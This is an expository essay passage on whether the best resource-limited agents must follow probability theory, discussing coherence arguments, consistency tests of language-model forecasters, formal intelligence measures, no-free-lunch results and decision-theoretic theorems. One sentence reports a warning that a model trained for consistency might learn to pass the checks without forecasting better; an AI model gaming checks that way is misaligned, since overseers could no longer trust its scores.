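Boris Babic's *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) argues that Bayesian updating can also make an incoherent agent less coherent, depending on what it observes. For example, an agent might have a credence of 0.10 that an alarm will go off, 0.06 that it will go off because of a fire, and 0.06 that it will go off for some other reason. The last two should add up to 0.10, but they add up to 0.12. If the alarm goes off, the agent divides each of them by 0.10 and has a credence of 0.6 in a fire and 0.6 in no fire, so the excess grows from 0.02 to 0.2. If the alarm stays silent, and the agent's credences about that case were coherent, the inconsistency disappears. Babic concludes that comparing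 incoherent agents by their degree of coherence makes their rationality depend too much on luck.

### Credences as guides to action

Konek thinks Staffel's argument uses the wrong measure of practical value. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both have perfectly coherent credences, so neither is open to a Dutch book, but the forecaster's credences are a much better guide to action.

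In Konek's main example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is 0.2, as it should be, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. He has to choose between two options:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option F | 3 | 4 |
| Option G | −1 | 6 |

If Joshua relies on his credence in heads, he expects 3.8 from F and 4.6 from G, so he chooses G, which is the right choice given the real chances. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails. As he moves towards them, his exposure to Dutch books falls steadily, but once his credence in heads passes 1/3 he switches to F, which pays 0.8 less on average. If he relied on his credence in tails instead, he would choose F both at the start and at 0.5, because he needs a credence in tails above 2/3 to prefer G. Moving to the coherent credences can therefore make his choice in this decision worse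 but can't improve it.

Joshua should raise his credence in tails from 0.2 towards 0.8 and leave his credence in heads at 0.2. Moving halfway there, to (0.2, 0.5), cuts his sure loss per dollar staked from 0.3 to 0.15. Moving halfway to (0.5, 0.5), to (0.35, 0.35), cuts it by the same amount but leaves him with an average squared error of 0.545 instead of 0.41. Konek adds that the slightly incoherent credences (0.2, 0.794) do at least as well on average as (0.5, 0.5) in every choice between two options that depends on the toss.

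This does not contradict De Bona and Staffel. Their method guarantees an improvement for someone who knows nothing about the coin, and Staffel does not claim that everyone should use it. But an agent usually has some relevant knowledge, and will often do better by using it than by making the smallest change that restores coherence.

Konek suggests replacing exposure to Dutch books with a measure of how well credences guide action. For each choice between two options that the agent might face, he calculates how far the payoff of the option its credence recommends falls short of the best available. The measure is the average shortfall, weighted by how likely each choice is or how much the agent cares about it. For credences in A and not-A, Konek proves that some step towards coherence is certain to improve both accuracy and guidance, as long as the measures of the two are similar enough. If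 the measures differ too much, there may be no such step, and he gives an example with credences of 0.9 and 0.2 and two reasonable measures.

The weights in Konek's average depend on the choices the agent will face. The value of a step towards coherence therefore depends on the agent's environment and goals, which the laws of probability don't describe.

### Accurate methods that produce inconsistency

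An agent with limited resources forms its credences through methods of thinking that take time and effort, rather than choosing them directly. David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that the methods that give the best judgements and decisions are often not the most coherent ones.

One of his examples is buying a car. A simple method is to rank the features by importance and choose the car that is best on the first one, looking at the next feature only to break a tie. Someone who cares most about price will then always buy the cheapest car, even if another costs slightly more and is far safer. An obvious improvement is to ignore price differences below $1,000 and let safety decide in those cases. Thorstad applies this rule to three cars:

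| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

The buyer prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the prices are close and the first car is safer. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so the buyer prefers C to A. These preferences form a circle, which the cruder method never produces.

A similar problem affects factual judgements. "Take the best" is a rule for judging which of two cities is larger. It checks clues, such as whether a city has an airport, in order of reliability and stops at the first one that favours either city. A more careful version continues until one city is two clues ahead. Thorstad shows that this version can judge A larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A.

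Using several methods creates further conflicts. For example, a shopper carefully compares two breakfast cereals, chooses the muesli, and then buys it every week out of habit. Over time, the boxes shrink and the price rises. Eventually the shopper compares again and switches to granola, although nothing has changed since the previous week. The last two purchases don't fit any single preference. A shopper who used one quick rule every week, such as buying the better-tasting cereal, would be consistent but would keep buying the muesli after it had become a bad deal.

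The car buyer could instead give each car a single score that combines price and safety, which would never produce circular preferences. With two features and three cars, this is clearly the better method. Thorstad answers that agents with limited resources often can't consider all the relevant information, so they have to decide case by case what to look at. That is plausible when there are dozens of features and they take effort to find out. But he offers examples and general reasoning, not measurements of how much accuracy the agent gains, and he says only that the tradeoff is common.

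Thorstad points out that his argument is compatible with De Bona and Staffel's theorem. The theorem compares finished sets of credences, regardless of how the agent arrived at them, whereas Thorstad compares methods, including what each one prevents the agent from doing. Goertzel asked about systems with a fixed amount of resources, so Thorstad's comparison is more relevant. It suggests that the most accurate system possible with a given amount of resources will sometimes be less consistent than another system that uses the same amount.

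### Goertzel's derivation from approximate consistency

Goertzel returned to the problem in the paper *Probability Theory Ensues from Assumptions of Approximate Consistency*. He presented it at the AGI-13 conference in Beijing (31 July to 3 August 2013, according to IEET).

Cox's theorem starts from exact conditions, which a limited agent can't always meet. Goertzel instead assumed that the agent's judgements are only approximately consistent, and derived probability theory from that. This matters because we might learn nothing about slightly inconsistent agents from a result that holds only under perfect consistency.

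The strength of such a result depends on what "approximately" covers, because small errors in single steps can add up to a large one. Suppose an agent is certain that one of a hundred lottery tickets will win and has a credence of 0.0199 in each. Starting with one ticket, it adds the others to a group one at a time, and each addition raises its credence that the group contains the winner by 0.01 less than the addition law requires. After 99 additions, its credence that one of the hundred will win is exactly 1, but the agent would pay $1.99 for a hundred tickets that together return $1.00. Ruling this out requires assuming approximate consistency across the whole set of beliefs, which takes far more computation to achieve than approximate consistency in each step. An approximate version of Cox's theorem also has to specify how closely each of the extra conditions that Halpern examined must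 hold.

The derivation also doesn't show that an intelligent agent should be approximately consistent, because it assumes this. An agent could satisfy the assumption and still be bad at achieving its goals. For example, Joshua could be fully consistent at (0.5, 0.5) and choose the wrong option. An agent that breaks the assumption might also do better because it used its time for something else, as Thorstad's shopper does. To answer his own question, Goertzel would have needed another premise connecting consistency with success for agents with a fixed amount of computing power.

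By 2021, Goertzel no longer described intelligence in a way that would allow a single ranking. He wrote that intelligence is open-ended and that no number or list of numbers measures it, although one can measure particular aspects, such as skill at achieving goals. He also thought that high general intelligence under limited resources relies heavily on "cognitive synergy", his term for different kinds of learning helping one another. A system could be good at this without following probability theory especially closely.

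### Evidence from people and animals

If consistency generally made agents more competent, more capable agents would tend to be more consistent. Comparisons between species seem to show the opposite. Thorstad reports that many of the inconsistencies psychologists have found in people are less common in other animals, and that researchers document them most often in relatively sophisticated animals. He cites experiments in which bonobos, chimpanzees and starlings, like people, responded differently to the same options depending on how the experimenters presented them, whereas nobody has credibly documented any inconsistency in plants.

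This does not show that inconsistency helps. An animal with few beliefs and simple habits has fewer that can conflict, and scientists have run many more experiments on human reasoning, so they have had more chances to find inconsistencies there. Thorstad's explanation is that complex thinking makes agents more accurate but also gives them more ways to contradict themselves. If he is right, inconsistency is a side effect of something useful, and removing it might or might not do harm.

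Research on human judgement has found that very simple rules can be accurate. In many settings, people who just count the clues on each side do about as well as linear regression, which calculates a separate weight for each clue. Take the best also does well in many settings and needs little effort. Such results have led some psychologists, including Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), to place less weight on coherence as a standard for limited agents. But a rule can be both accurate and consistent. Take the best, for example, never produces a circle. To show that incoherence does people little harm, researchers would have to compare how well more and less coherent people do, and then test whether making people more coherent improves their results.

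### Evidence from language models

Language models are easier to study, because researchers can ask one the same question in many forms without its earlier answers affecting later ones. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that give consistent forecasts also give accurate ones. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 generated from news articles, all about events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. From these they built groups of logically related questions, such as whether an event will happen and whether it will not, and asked each question separately. Most of the forecasters answered 5,000 groups, 500 for each of ten consistency checks.

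Paleka and colleagues measured a model's inconsistency as the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against its forecasts in a market whose prices shift with each trade. This measure penalizes inconsistency more when forecasts are near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite score about 0.01, while forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 score about 0.06, although both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1. A model failed a check if it scored 0.01 or more. They measured accuracy by the squared error of each forecast.

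The table shows five of the ten checks. The failure rates are for o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The correlations are across all the forecasters, and a positive number means that forecasters who were more inconsistent tended to make larger errors. Each cell gives the result for the forecasting-site questions first, then the result for the news questions.

| What the check requires | Failures by o1-mini | Correlation with forecasting error |
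|---|---|---|
| P and not-P add up to 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| P is no more probable than anything it implies | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| "P or Q" equals P plus "Q without P" | 60%, 63% | 0.20, 0.63 |
| "P and Q" equals P times "Q given P" | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

A model that was capable for its time therefore contradicted itself on more than half of the simplest pairs. These models date from 2024. Current models are far more capable, so their failure rates may be quite different.

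The correlations vary a lot between checks. Combined over all ten, they are 0.62 and 0.49. The differences may partly reflect which checks a forecaster can pass by always answering 50%. Such a forecaster passes the first three checks in the table without knowing anything, but it fails the last two, because 0.5 equals neither 0.5 + 0.5 nor 0.5 × 0.5. It fails only three of the ten checks, and on the news questions those three have the highest correlations with error. The pattern is weaker on the forecasting-site questions, where one of the three has a correlation of only 0.20. Still, consistency seems to be a better sign of accuracy when a forecaster can't achieve it by giving uninformative answers.

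These correlations don't show that consistency makes a model more accurate. Paleka and colleagues say that better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting, which accounts for part of the connection. They also compared forecasting error with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Those correlations were 0.55 and 0.38, not much lower than the combined figures for consistency. The combined figures rose to 0.85 and 0.66 when they scored inconsistency another way. But the group of forecasters was small, and Paleka and colleagues don't guarantee that the pattern will hold for later models. They also mention a 2023 study by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation, on a test of truthfulness, between accuracy and consistency across different wordings.

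To test whether consistency itself makes a model better, one has to make the model more consistent and see what happens. Paleka and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI. They wrote a program that takes a question, generates related ones, collects the model's answers and replaces them with the consistent set that a trader would bet on. If the model gives an event and its opposite a probability of 0.6 each, the program answers 0.5. They also applied the program to its own output, up to four layers deep.

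The program made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it was correcting for, and adding layers made them more consistent still. But it did not reliably improve consistency on the other checks or the accuracy of the forecasts. These experiments were preliminary and used one small model and only three of the ten checks. They are still more relevant to Goertzel's question than the correlations, because they changed the forecaster's consistency while keeping the same underlying model.

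The result doesn't conflict with De Bona and Staffel's theorem, even though the program moves the forecasts towards consistency in much the way they describe. The theorem is about the total error over a whole group of related propositions. Moving the forecasts for an event and its opposite from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5) always reduces their total error, but if the event happens, the error on that question alone rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer for someone who wants to know only whether the event will happen.

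The corrections also take computing power. Each layer needs forecasts on several questions from the layer below it, so the number of forecasts multiplies with every layer, which limited how many versions Paleka and colleagues could test. They suggest that developers could instead train a model to be consistent, which would avoid the extra forecasts each time someone uses it. But they warn that such a model might learn to pass the consistency checks without forecasting any better, and that preventing this might require adding harder checks during training.

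## What a proof of optimality would have to state

The experiment with GPT-4o mini tested one way of making one forecaster more consistent, on one set of questions. Goertzel wanted a proof about all systems with a given amount of resources. Nobody could prove or refute his claim as he worded it, because he did not specify the machine, the problems it will face or how to score it. A theorem that answered him would have to read something like this:

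*Of all the programs that can run on machine M within resource limit R, the one with the highest score S, averaged over environments E and goals G with weights w, is also the closest to probability theory by measure d.*

Somebody has to choose what each letter stands for, and different choices make the statement true, false or trivial.

### Every system, the best system or the average one

Goertzel asked only about the most intelligent system. A stronger theorem would be that, of any two programs, the one that follows probability theory more closely scores at least as high. This is false for almost any choice of the other terms, because a perfectly coherent program with mistaken credences can score lower than a slightly incoherent one that has learned more.

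A weaker theorem would be that programs that follow probability theory more closely score higher on average. But the average depends on which programs are included. Nearly all possible programs of a given length do nothing useful, so if each one counts equally, a designer would learn little from the average about the few worth building.

The version about the best system assumes that a best system exists. Only finitely many programs fit in a machine with fixed memory, so at least one has the highest score and is therefore boundedly optimal. If only computing time is limited and programs can be any length, there may be no best program, because a longer one can always store more answers in advance.

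John Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, finds a similar problem with plans. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices, and the first is slightly more convenient. Going to the second office and then recharging its battery is better than only going to the first, but going to the first and then recharging is better still. Pollock concludes that outside toy problems there is usually no best plan, because one can almost always add another useful step. He accepts that a complete plan for the agent's whole life would avoid this difficulty, but an agent that distinguished only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would need to plan for about 10^90 situations. Similarly, a best program for a fixed machine could exist even if no designer could find it.

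The theorem also has to define how it measures an agent's closeness to probability theory, since two reasonable measures can rank the same agents in opposite orders. The measure has to cover programs that have no degrees of belief. For example, if a chess program looks up its moves in a table, we can't measure how close it is to probability theory until we decide how to infer degrees of belief from its moves.

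### Counting the cost of thinking

Some definitions of intelligence include resources and others don't. In Legg and Hutter's collection, the inventor Ray Kurzweil defines it as the ability to use "optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals". Goertzel's definition doesn't mention resources.

Legg and Hutter turned their own definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It is one case of a general form that *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls a weighted intelligence measure:

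score of agent π = the sum, over all environments μ, of w(μ) × V(π, μ).

Here w(μ) is the nonnegative weight of environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there. The formula has no separate term for goals, because each environment gives rewards and the agent's goal is to collect them. It also doesn't account for computation. As *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out, two agents that act identically get the same score even if one needs infinitely more computing power.

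Goertzel later proposed a version that specifies more of the terms. He gave each goal its own weight, which can vary with the environment, and measured success over a period that suits the goal. In a further version, he divided the agent's success at each goal by the resources it used.

Dividing a program's score by the resources it uses can change which program wins. Suppose one program scores 0.5 using 1 unit of computation and another scores 0.9 using 10 units. Under a fixed limit of 10 units, the second is better. After division, the first is better, with 0.5 against 0.09. But a program that scores 0.01 using a thousandth of a unit would then get 10 and beat them both. A fixed limit is closer to Goertzel's original question and doesn't favour programs that do almost no computation. He also suggested treating low resource use as one objective among several, but then there may be no single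 winner.

### When every environment counts equally

Suppose an agent sees three results, each heads or tails, and has to guess the fourth. If all sixteen possible sequences of four results count equally, every rule for guessing is right in exactly eight of them. The sequences form eight pairs that differ only in the last result, and the agent makes the same guess for both sequences in a pair, so it is right in one of them. Guessing that a run of heads will continue therefore does no better than guessing that it will end.

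This is a small case of a no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over all problems of a certain kind. Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) proves a similar result for scores of the type Legg and Hutter use. Its environments are finite-state machines in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the agent's next observation and its reward. Hibbard gave equal weight to all machines with the same number of states and required that no machine ever return to an earlier state. Every agent then gets the same score, the plain average of the possible rewards, which is 1/2 if the only rewards are 0 and 1.

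The proof also pairs each environment that pays 1 for a certain action in a certain state with one that pays 0 at that point and is otherwise identical. The agent acts the same way in both until it gets there, because it has seen no difference between them. It can't return to the state to use what it has learned, so on average no way of choosing actions earns more than any other.

With these weights, Goertzel's theorem is only trivially true. The most coherent program is among the best because all programs, including the least coherent, tie for the highest score. An agent whose prior matched the sixteen equal weights would have a credence of 1/2 in heads whatever it had seen. It would be in the same position as someone using Davis's model in which photographs of priests provide no information about other priests.

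*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that no-free-lunch theorems assume any observation is equally possible at any point, which seems absurd in real situations. An agent can learn if its environment has some structure, even if nobody specifies the kind in advance. Hibbard also rejected the equal weights, although he thought the physical universe meets his other condition, because the second law of thermodynamics keeps it from returning to exactly the same state. People can still make predictions because new situations resemble old ones. A useful score therefore has to give more weight to environments where the past helps predict the future.

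### Weights that favour simple environments

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) contrasts equal weights with weights that favour simple hypotheses. Legg and Hutter similarly favour simple environments. They give each environment a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so each extra bit halves the weight.

But the length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs it. Hibbard showed that for any environment, such as a game of chess, one can design a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces that environment and the programs for all others begin with eleven zeros. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have a weight of less than a thousandth. By this measure, the most intelligent agent is essentially the best chess player.

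A perfectly Bayesian agent can do very badly under an unlucky choice of prior weights. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) notes that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has the highest possible score if the score and AIXI's prior use the same reference machine. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that if the machines differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable way of acting can score close to the maximum.

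They constructed a prior that gives a high probability to a world that is normal as long as the agent behaves in some arbitrary prescribed way, but gives it no reward for the rest of time if it ever deviates. An agent with this prior obeys unless it expects almost nothing from obeying, so it never learns that deviating wouldn't end its rewards. Its beliefs are coherent throughout, so if d measures only coherence, no proof of Goertzel's theorem can hold for all weights.

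Leaving out the weights doesn't help either. One could call an agent optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that, over all computable environments, every agent is optimal in this sense, because wherever another agent first acts differently, some environment rewards the original agent's choice more.

Hibbard suggested describing environments as programs in an ordinary programming language that works with numbers, with a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum is meant to stop a few very simple environments from dominating the score. Environments described by short programs in such a language usually respond smoothly to small changes in the agent's actions, so an agent can learn from similar cases. Hibbard chose weights that favour worlds like ours, which is sensible if the agent will work in ours. He also found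 no obviously right way to weight rewards over time. Counting early rewards most lets an agent score well through lucky guesses in simple environments, while counting only late ones ignores how quickly the agent learns.

### Yudkowsky's restatement

Yudkowsky avoided the search for neutral weights in his reply to Goertzel on the AGI list. He did not think a mind that evaluates probabilities is automatically the best use of limited computing power. A programmer who knows the task is to solve Sudoku puzzles should write a Sudoku solver, and one who knows the exact puzzle and its solution should write a program that just prints the solution. Both programs will beat a general mind at their task without needing any credences.

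The stored answer is better only because of what the programmer knows. If the puzzle could be any Sudoku, the program would need a table covering more than 10^21 completed grids, so the solver would be better. If the task might be something other than Sudoku, the solver may be useless. Yudkowsky concluded that whether a use of computing power is rational depends on the programmer's uncertainty about the environment. He therefore asked what a programmer must be uncertain of before it is rational to spend limited computing power on a mind that processes probabilities. He thought such cases are rare and that they define work on AGI.

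This specifies several things that Goertzel's theorem leaves open. The weights on environments are the programmer's credences, the goals are the programmer's goals, and the score is the utility the programmer expects from running the program. Closeness to probability theory no longer has to be measured, because Yudkowsky asks only whether the best program processes probabilities.

His tentative answer was that such a program makes sense when the programmer

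- can identify some of the structure of the environment,
- is extremely uncertain about other parts of it, and
- believes that the unknown parts have structure too, and are not just random noise.

Yudkowsky called the best program under these conditions a "Probabilistic Structure Identifier and Exploiter". The last condition excludes worlds like Hibbard's, in which nobody can learn anything useful. The programmer needs some knowledge at the start because the program has to serve a goal. In Yudkowsky's example, the goal is to feed starving children in Africa. A programmer who knew nothing that identified these children could not write a program to feed them, or recognise that food mattered if the program discovered it.

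Yudkowsky also described a case between Sudoku and general intelligence. If he knew the statistical structure of a problem, he would write a program that processed probabilities using calculations fixed in advance. One of Pollock's puzzles shows that even such a program is sometimes unnecessary. There are 300 blocks on a table, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Each removed block earns $100 and each push costs $2. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy. The arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only 10% of the time. The agent has 300 chances to push and can pay $1 between pushes to look at the table.

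The first push of any button has a 55% chance of success and is worth $53 on average. If the block stays on the table, it must be greasy, and another push is worth only $8. The best plan is therefore to push each button once without looking at the results. A designer can use probabilities to prove that this plan is best, but the finished program is just a list of 300 buttons. The people Pollock asked found the plan quickly, but none of the probabilistic planning programs he had surveyed could solve the problem.

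### The attempt in 2006 and the proposed programme

Yudkowsky said that he could not yet state his answer precisely. It is fairly simple to show that a programmer who is 90% sure of an event should want the program to give it a probability of 90%, if the program uses probabilities at all. He did not know how to show that a general mind should use them. He had tried in 2006, in case the problem was easier than it looked, but did not succeed. He concluded that only a fairly sophisticated mind could carry out the reasoning that would justify using probabilities. He didn't know how to specify some parts of that mind, so he put the problem aside.

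He proposed that researchers start with easy cases and let the programmer's knowledge become vaguer at each step:

1. Calculate the expected utility of using well-known uninformative priors, which are meant to represent knowing very little, in plausible problems.
2. Do the same for a program that learns a Bayesian network whose structure is hidden. The programmer knows how likely each structure is and how the nodes behave, for example that each cause can independently produce the effect, but not the strengths of the connections.
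3. Let the unknown part be a Boolean formula, built from "and", "or" and "not", and then perhaps some classes of arbitrary machines.
4. Attempt the calculation for Levin search, a method that tries all possible programs and gives more time to the shorter ones.

He thought the last step might be possible but would be very impressed if anyone managed it. Levin search is general because it tries every program, which also makes it slow. A message in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* notes that the "constant factors" in the theory of such methods include the overhead of trying every other program before reaching the best one. Yudkowsky excluded Solomonoff induction, which weights all possible explanations by program length, because it is uncomputable and, he said, therefore ill-defined. Something uncomputable can have an exact definition, so a better reason to exclude it is that no machine can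 run it.

His restatement assumes that the programmer should have probabilities and maximise expected utility, and Wang would have no reason to accept that assumption. It also brings back Savage's problem, because a perfectly coherent programmer who knew the puzzle would already be certain of the solution and would never write a solver. The early steps of the programme avoid this by using problems small enough for the programmer to analyse completely.

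### A coin of unknown bias

A coin illustrates the first step. The programmer doesn't know how often it lands heads and treats every frequency from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The program is given the results of some flips and then predicts the next one.

| Rule | Chance that the guess is right |
|---|---|
| Always guess heads | 1/2 |
| Repeat the first flip | 2/3 |
| Follow the majority of three flips | 7/10 |
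| Follow the majority of 101 flips | about 0.748 |
| Know the bias and guess the likelier side | 3/4 |

If the coin lands heads with frequency p, two flips match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which averages 2/3 over all values of p. With three flips, the programmer considers 0, 1, 2 and 3 heads equally likely. As in the earlier comparison with NARS, the probability of heads after h heads in n flips is (h + 1) / (n + 2). The majority guess is right with probability 4/5 if all three flips agree and 3/5 if they split two to one. Each case happens half the time, so the average is 7/10. Even somebody who knew p would be right only 3/4 of the time on average, because many of the possible coins are close to fair.

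Before the flips, the programmer can only give heads on the fourth a probability of 1/2, but can already calculate that the majority rule will be right 70% of the time. Yudkowsky wanted this kind of result, in which the programmer expects a program to help without knowing what it will answer. The benefit comes from how the prior weights the possible sequences. The uniform prior gives four heads in a row a probability of 1/5 and each sequence with two heads and two tails only 1/30, whereas the no-free-lunch weights gave every sequence 1/16.

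No rule that uses the same three flips can do better than the majority rule under this prior. But a program can follow the majority rule without using probabilities. It can add 1 for heads, subtract 1 for tails, and guess heads if the total is above 0. A program that applied Bayes' rule would make the same guesses after more calculation. On a machine with barely enough time to count, the counting program would be best.

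### Tickets at different prices

The counting rule is sufficient because the agent only has to choose the more likely side. Suppose instead that somebody offers it a ticket that pays $1 if the next flip is heads, at a price that varies between offers. After a single flip that landed heads, the probability of another head is 2/3, so the ticket pays about 67 cents on average. The agent should buy it at $0.60 and refuse it at $0.70, although heads is the better guess in both cases.

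Knowing which side is ahead, and by how much, is also no longer enough. After two heads and one tail, heads leads by one, just as it does after a single head, but its probability is now 3/5. A ticket at $0.63 is worth buying after the single head and not after the three flips. The agent therefore has to keep track of both the number of heads, h, and the number of flips, n. It can then buy whenever

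price in cents × (n + 2) < 100 × (h + 1).

After one head, the right side is 200. The left side is 180 at a price of 60 cents, so the agent buys, and 210 at 70 cents, so the agent refuses. The calculation uses only whole numbers, none of which is a probability.

Whether this agent has a credence of 2/3 depends on what "credence" means. If it is offered tickets at finer and finer prices, it switches from buying to refusing at 66⅔ cents, and in de Finetti's sense that price is its credence. But after one head, the agent's memory contains only the counts 1 and 1. The agent therefore agrees perfectly with probability theory if d measures betting prices, but may be far from it if d measures whether a program calculates with probabilities.

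The counts are also more useful to store than the probability because, as Wang argued, a single number doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Storing every decision would take much more memory. For up to ten flips and prices from 1 to 99 cents, a table would need 6,534 entries. Limited memory therefore favours storing a compact record and working out each decision from it, whether or not the agent calculates a probability to do so.

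How closely the best agent must match probability theory depends on the prices it may face. Suppose every ticket, on heads or tails, costs either $0.60 or $0.70. After one head, an agent that pays up to $0.62 for heads and up to $0.45 for tails will make every choice correctly, even though its two limits add up to $1.07. An agent needs limits of exactly 2/3 and 1/3 to be sure of choosing well only if any price is possible. In that case, a version of Goertzel's theorem is true, since the best program must behave as if it had coherent credences in heads and tails.

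### When the structure is unknown

The coin example leaves out the main part of Yudkowsky's answer, which is about environments whose structure the programmer doesn't know. To include this, suppose the programmer thinks the results are equally likely to come from a coin of unknown bias, as before, or from a device that strictly alternates between heads and tails, starting with either. The majority rule is still right 70% of the time with the coin, but it is always wrong with the device. After heads, tails, heads, for example, it guesses heads, and the next result is tails. Its average accuracy is 35%, worse than guessing at random.

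A program that considers both structures does much better. The probability of heads, tails, heads is 1/2 for the device, which alternates and is equally likely to start with either side, and 1/12 for the coin. These results make the device six times as likely as the coin, so the program guesses tails. It is always right with the device and right 2/3 of the time with the coin, for an average of 5/6. Its accuracy with the coin is slightly lower than before because a coin sometimes alternates by chance.

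A programmer could get the same 5/6 from a short rule without probabilities: if the three results alternate, guess that they will go on alternating, and otherwise follow the majority. The rule is easy to write because there are only two structures and eight possible sets of results. With twenty results there are more than a million sets, and with many possible structures the programmer can no longer work out the right guess for each set in advance. The program itself then has to search for the structure, and Yudkowsky expected probabilities to be worth the resources they use in that case. To prove him right, somebody would have to show that no program on the same machine finds equally good guesses with fewer resources.

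## Theorems about the best bounded agents

Several known theorems come close to such a proof. The oldest compares methods of deciding without counting the computation they use. Later ones compare programs that have to run on a real machine. Recently, researchers have also started from an agent that succeeds at its goals and proved what one must be able to infer from its choices. In each case, the agent itself may use probabilities, or the designer may use them only to judge the agent. Only the first would support the claim that a good mind should calculate with probabilities.

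### Wald's complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald studied rules that turn an observation into a decision. A rule's risk is its average loss from wrong decisions, and it depends on the true state of the world. One rule dominates another if its risk is lower in at least one state and higher in none. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it.

Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, considered all the Bayes rules, which are the rules that have the lowest average risk under some prior. According to Wikipedia's *Complete class theorem*, theorems of this type show that every admissible rule is a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules. Someone who uses any other rule could therefore switch to one that is sometimes better and never worse.

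Take the two coins from the beginning, one ordinary and one with heads on both sides. Somebody tosses one of them once, and the agent has to guess which it was. There are four rules:

| Rule | Chance of error if the coin is ordinary | Chance of error if it is double-headed |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "ordinary" | 0 | 1 |
| Always guess "double-headed" | 1 | 0 |
| Guess "double-headed" after heads, "ordinary" after tails | 1/2 | 0 |
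| Guess "ordinary" after heads, "double-headed" after tails | 1/2 | 1 |

The third rule dominates the second, and the first dominates the fourth. If the prior probability of the double-headed coin is q, the first rule is wrong with probability q and the third with probability (1 − q)/2. These are equal when q is 1/3, so the first rule is the Bayes rule when q is below 1/3 and the third is when q is above it.

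The general proof is easiest to see by plotting each rule as a point whose coordinates are its two risks. An agent can choose between two rules at random, which gives every point on the line segment between them, so the possible points form a convex shape. An admissible rule lies on the lower left edge. A straight line can touch the shape there without cutting into it, and its slope gives the prior for which the rule is best.

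With infinitely many states, some admissible rules are limits of Bayes rules rather than Bayes rules themselves. Suppose a thermometer's errors follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate. A Bayesian whose prior is a bell curve around 0 with variance v estimates the temperature by multiplying the reading by v/(v + 1), which is 1/2 if v is 1 and 0.99 if v is 99. Using the reading itself as the estimate is also admissible, but a Bayesian only approaches this rule as v grows.

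Unlike Cox's theorem, Wald's result connects probability with success. But admissibility is a low standard, since always guessing "ordinary" meets it without using the toss. The third rule also needs no calculation with probabilities. Someone who follows it behaves like a Bayesian whose prior is above 1/3, but doesn't need a prior.

Wald's risk counts only losses from wrong decisions. A rule in his sense specifies what to do after every possible observation, regardless of how long that takes to work out. The rule that dominates a quick and simple rule may therefore be too slow for any machine to run in time.

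His argument still works if we replace the rules with programs and count any loss from slowness as part of the risk. Suppose a machine can run only three programs. In two possible environments, the first has risks of 0 and 1, the second has risks of 1 and 0, and the third has a risk of 0.6 in both. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but tossing a coin to decide which of those two to install gives a risk of 0.5 in both environments, which is lower than the third program's. In general, if no program or random choice between programs dominates a given program, that program has the lowest average risk for some set of weights on the environments. These weights work like a prior, but the designer can use them to choose a program, and the program itself doesn't have to contain them.

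### Good's cost of thinking

The statistician I. J. Good tried to have the agent itself weigh how much computation its decisions take. In 1971, he distinguished ordinary rationality from what he called type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

Suppose an agent can win $10 by answering a yes-or-no question. A guess is right half the time, so it is worth $5 on average. A minute of calculation would raise the chance of a right answer to 90% but costs $2 in lost time, for a net value of $7. An hour would make the agent certain but costs $8, for a net value of $2. Under Good's rule, the agent should calculate for a minute.

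But to apply the rule, the agent has to know how much each calculation would help. If working that out costs another $1, the net value falls to $6, which is still better than guessing. If it costs $3, the agent should have guessed. Deciding whether to work it out is itself a decision about thinking, which raises the same problem again, and so on. At some point the agent has to act on a habit or a rough estimate that it has not justified in this way.

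Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe the same difficulty in chess. A type II player would examine the sequence of positions that leads it to the best move before its time runs out. But choosing that sequence may take far more computation than examining the positions. Good proposed a fairly simple and nearly practical procedure for chess, but Russell and Subramanian say it is far from optimal.

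Researchers can calculate the best policy for one level of the regress. *Bounded optimality*, a list of Eric Horvitz's papers, includes a 1990 report he wrote with J. S. Breese on dividing time between deciding what to compute and solving the problem. But somebody still has to calculate the ideal division.

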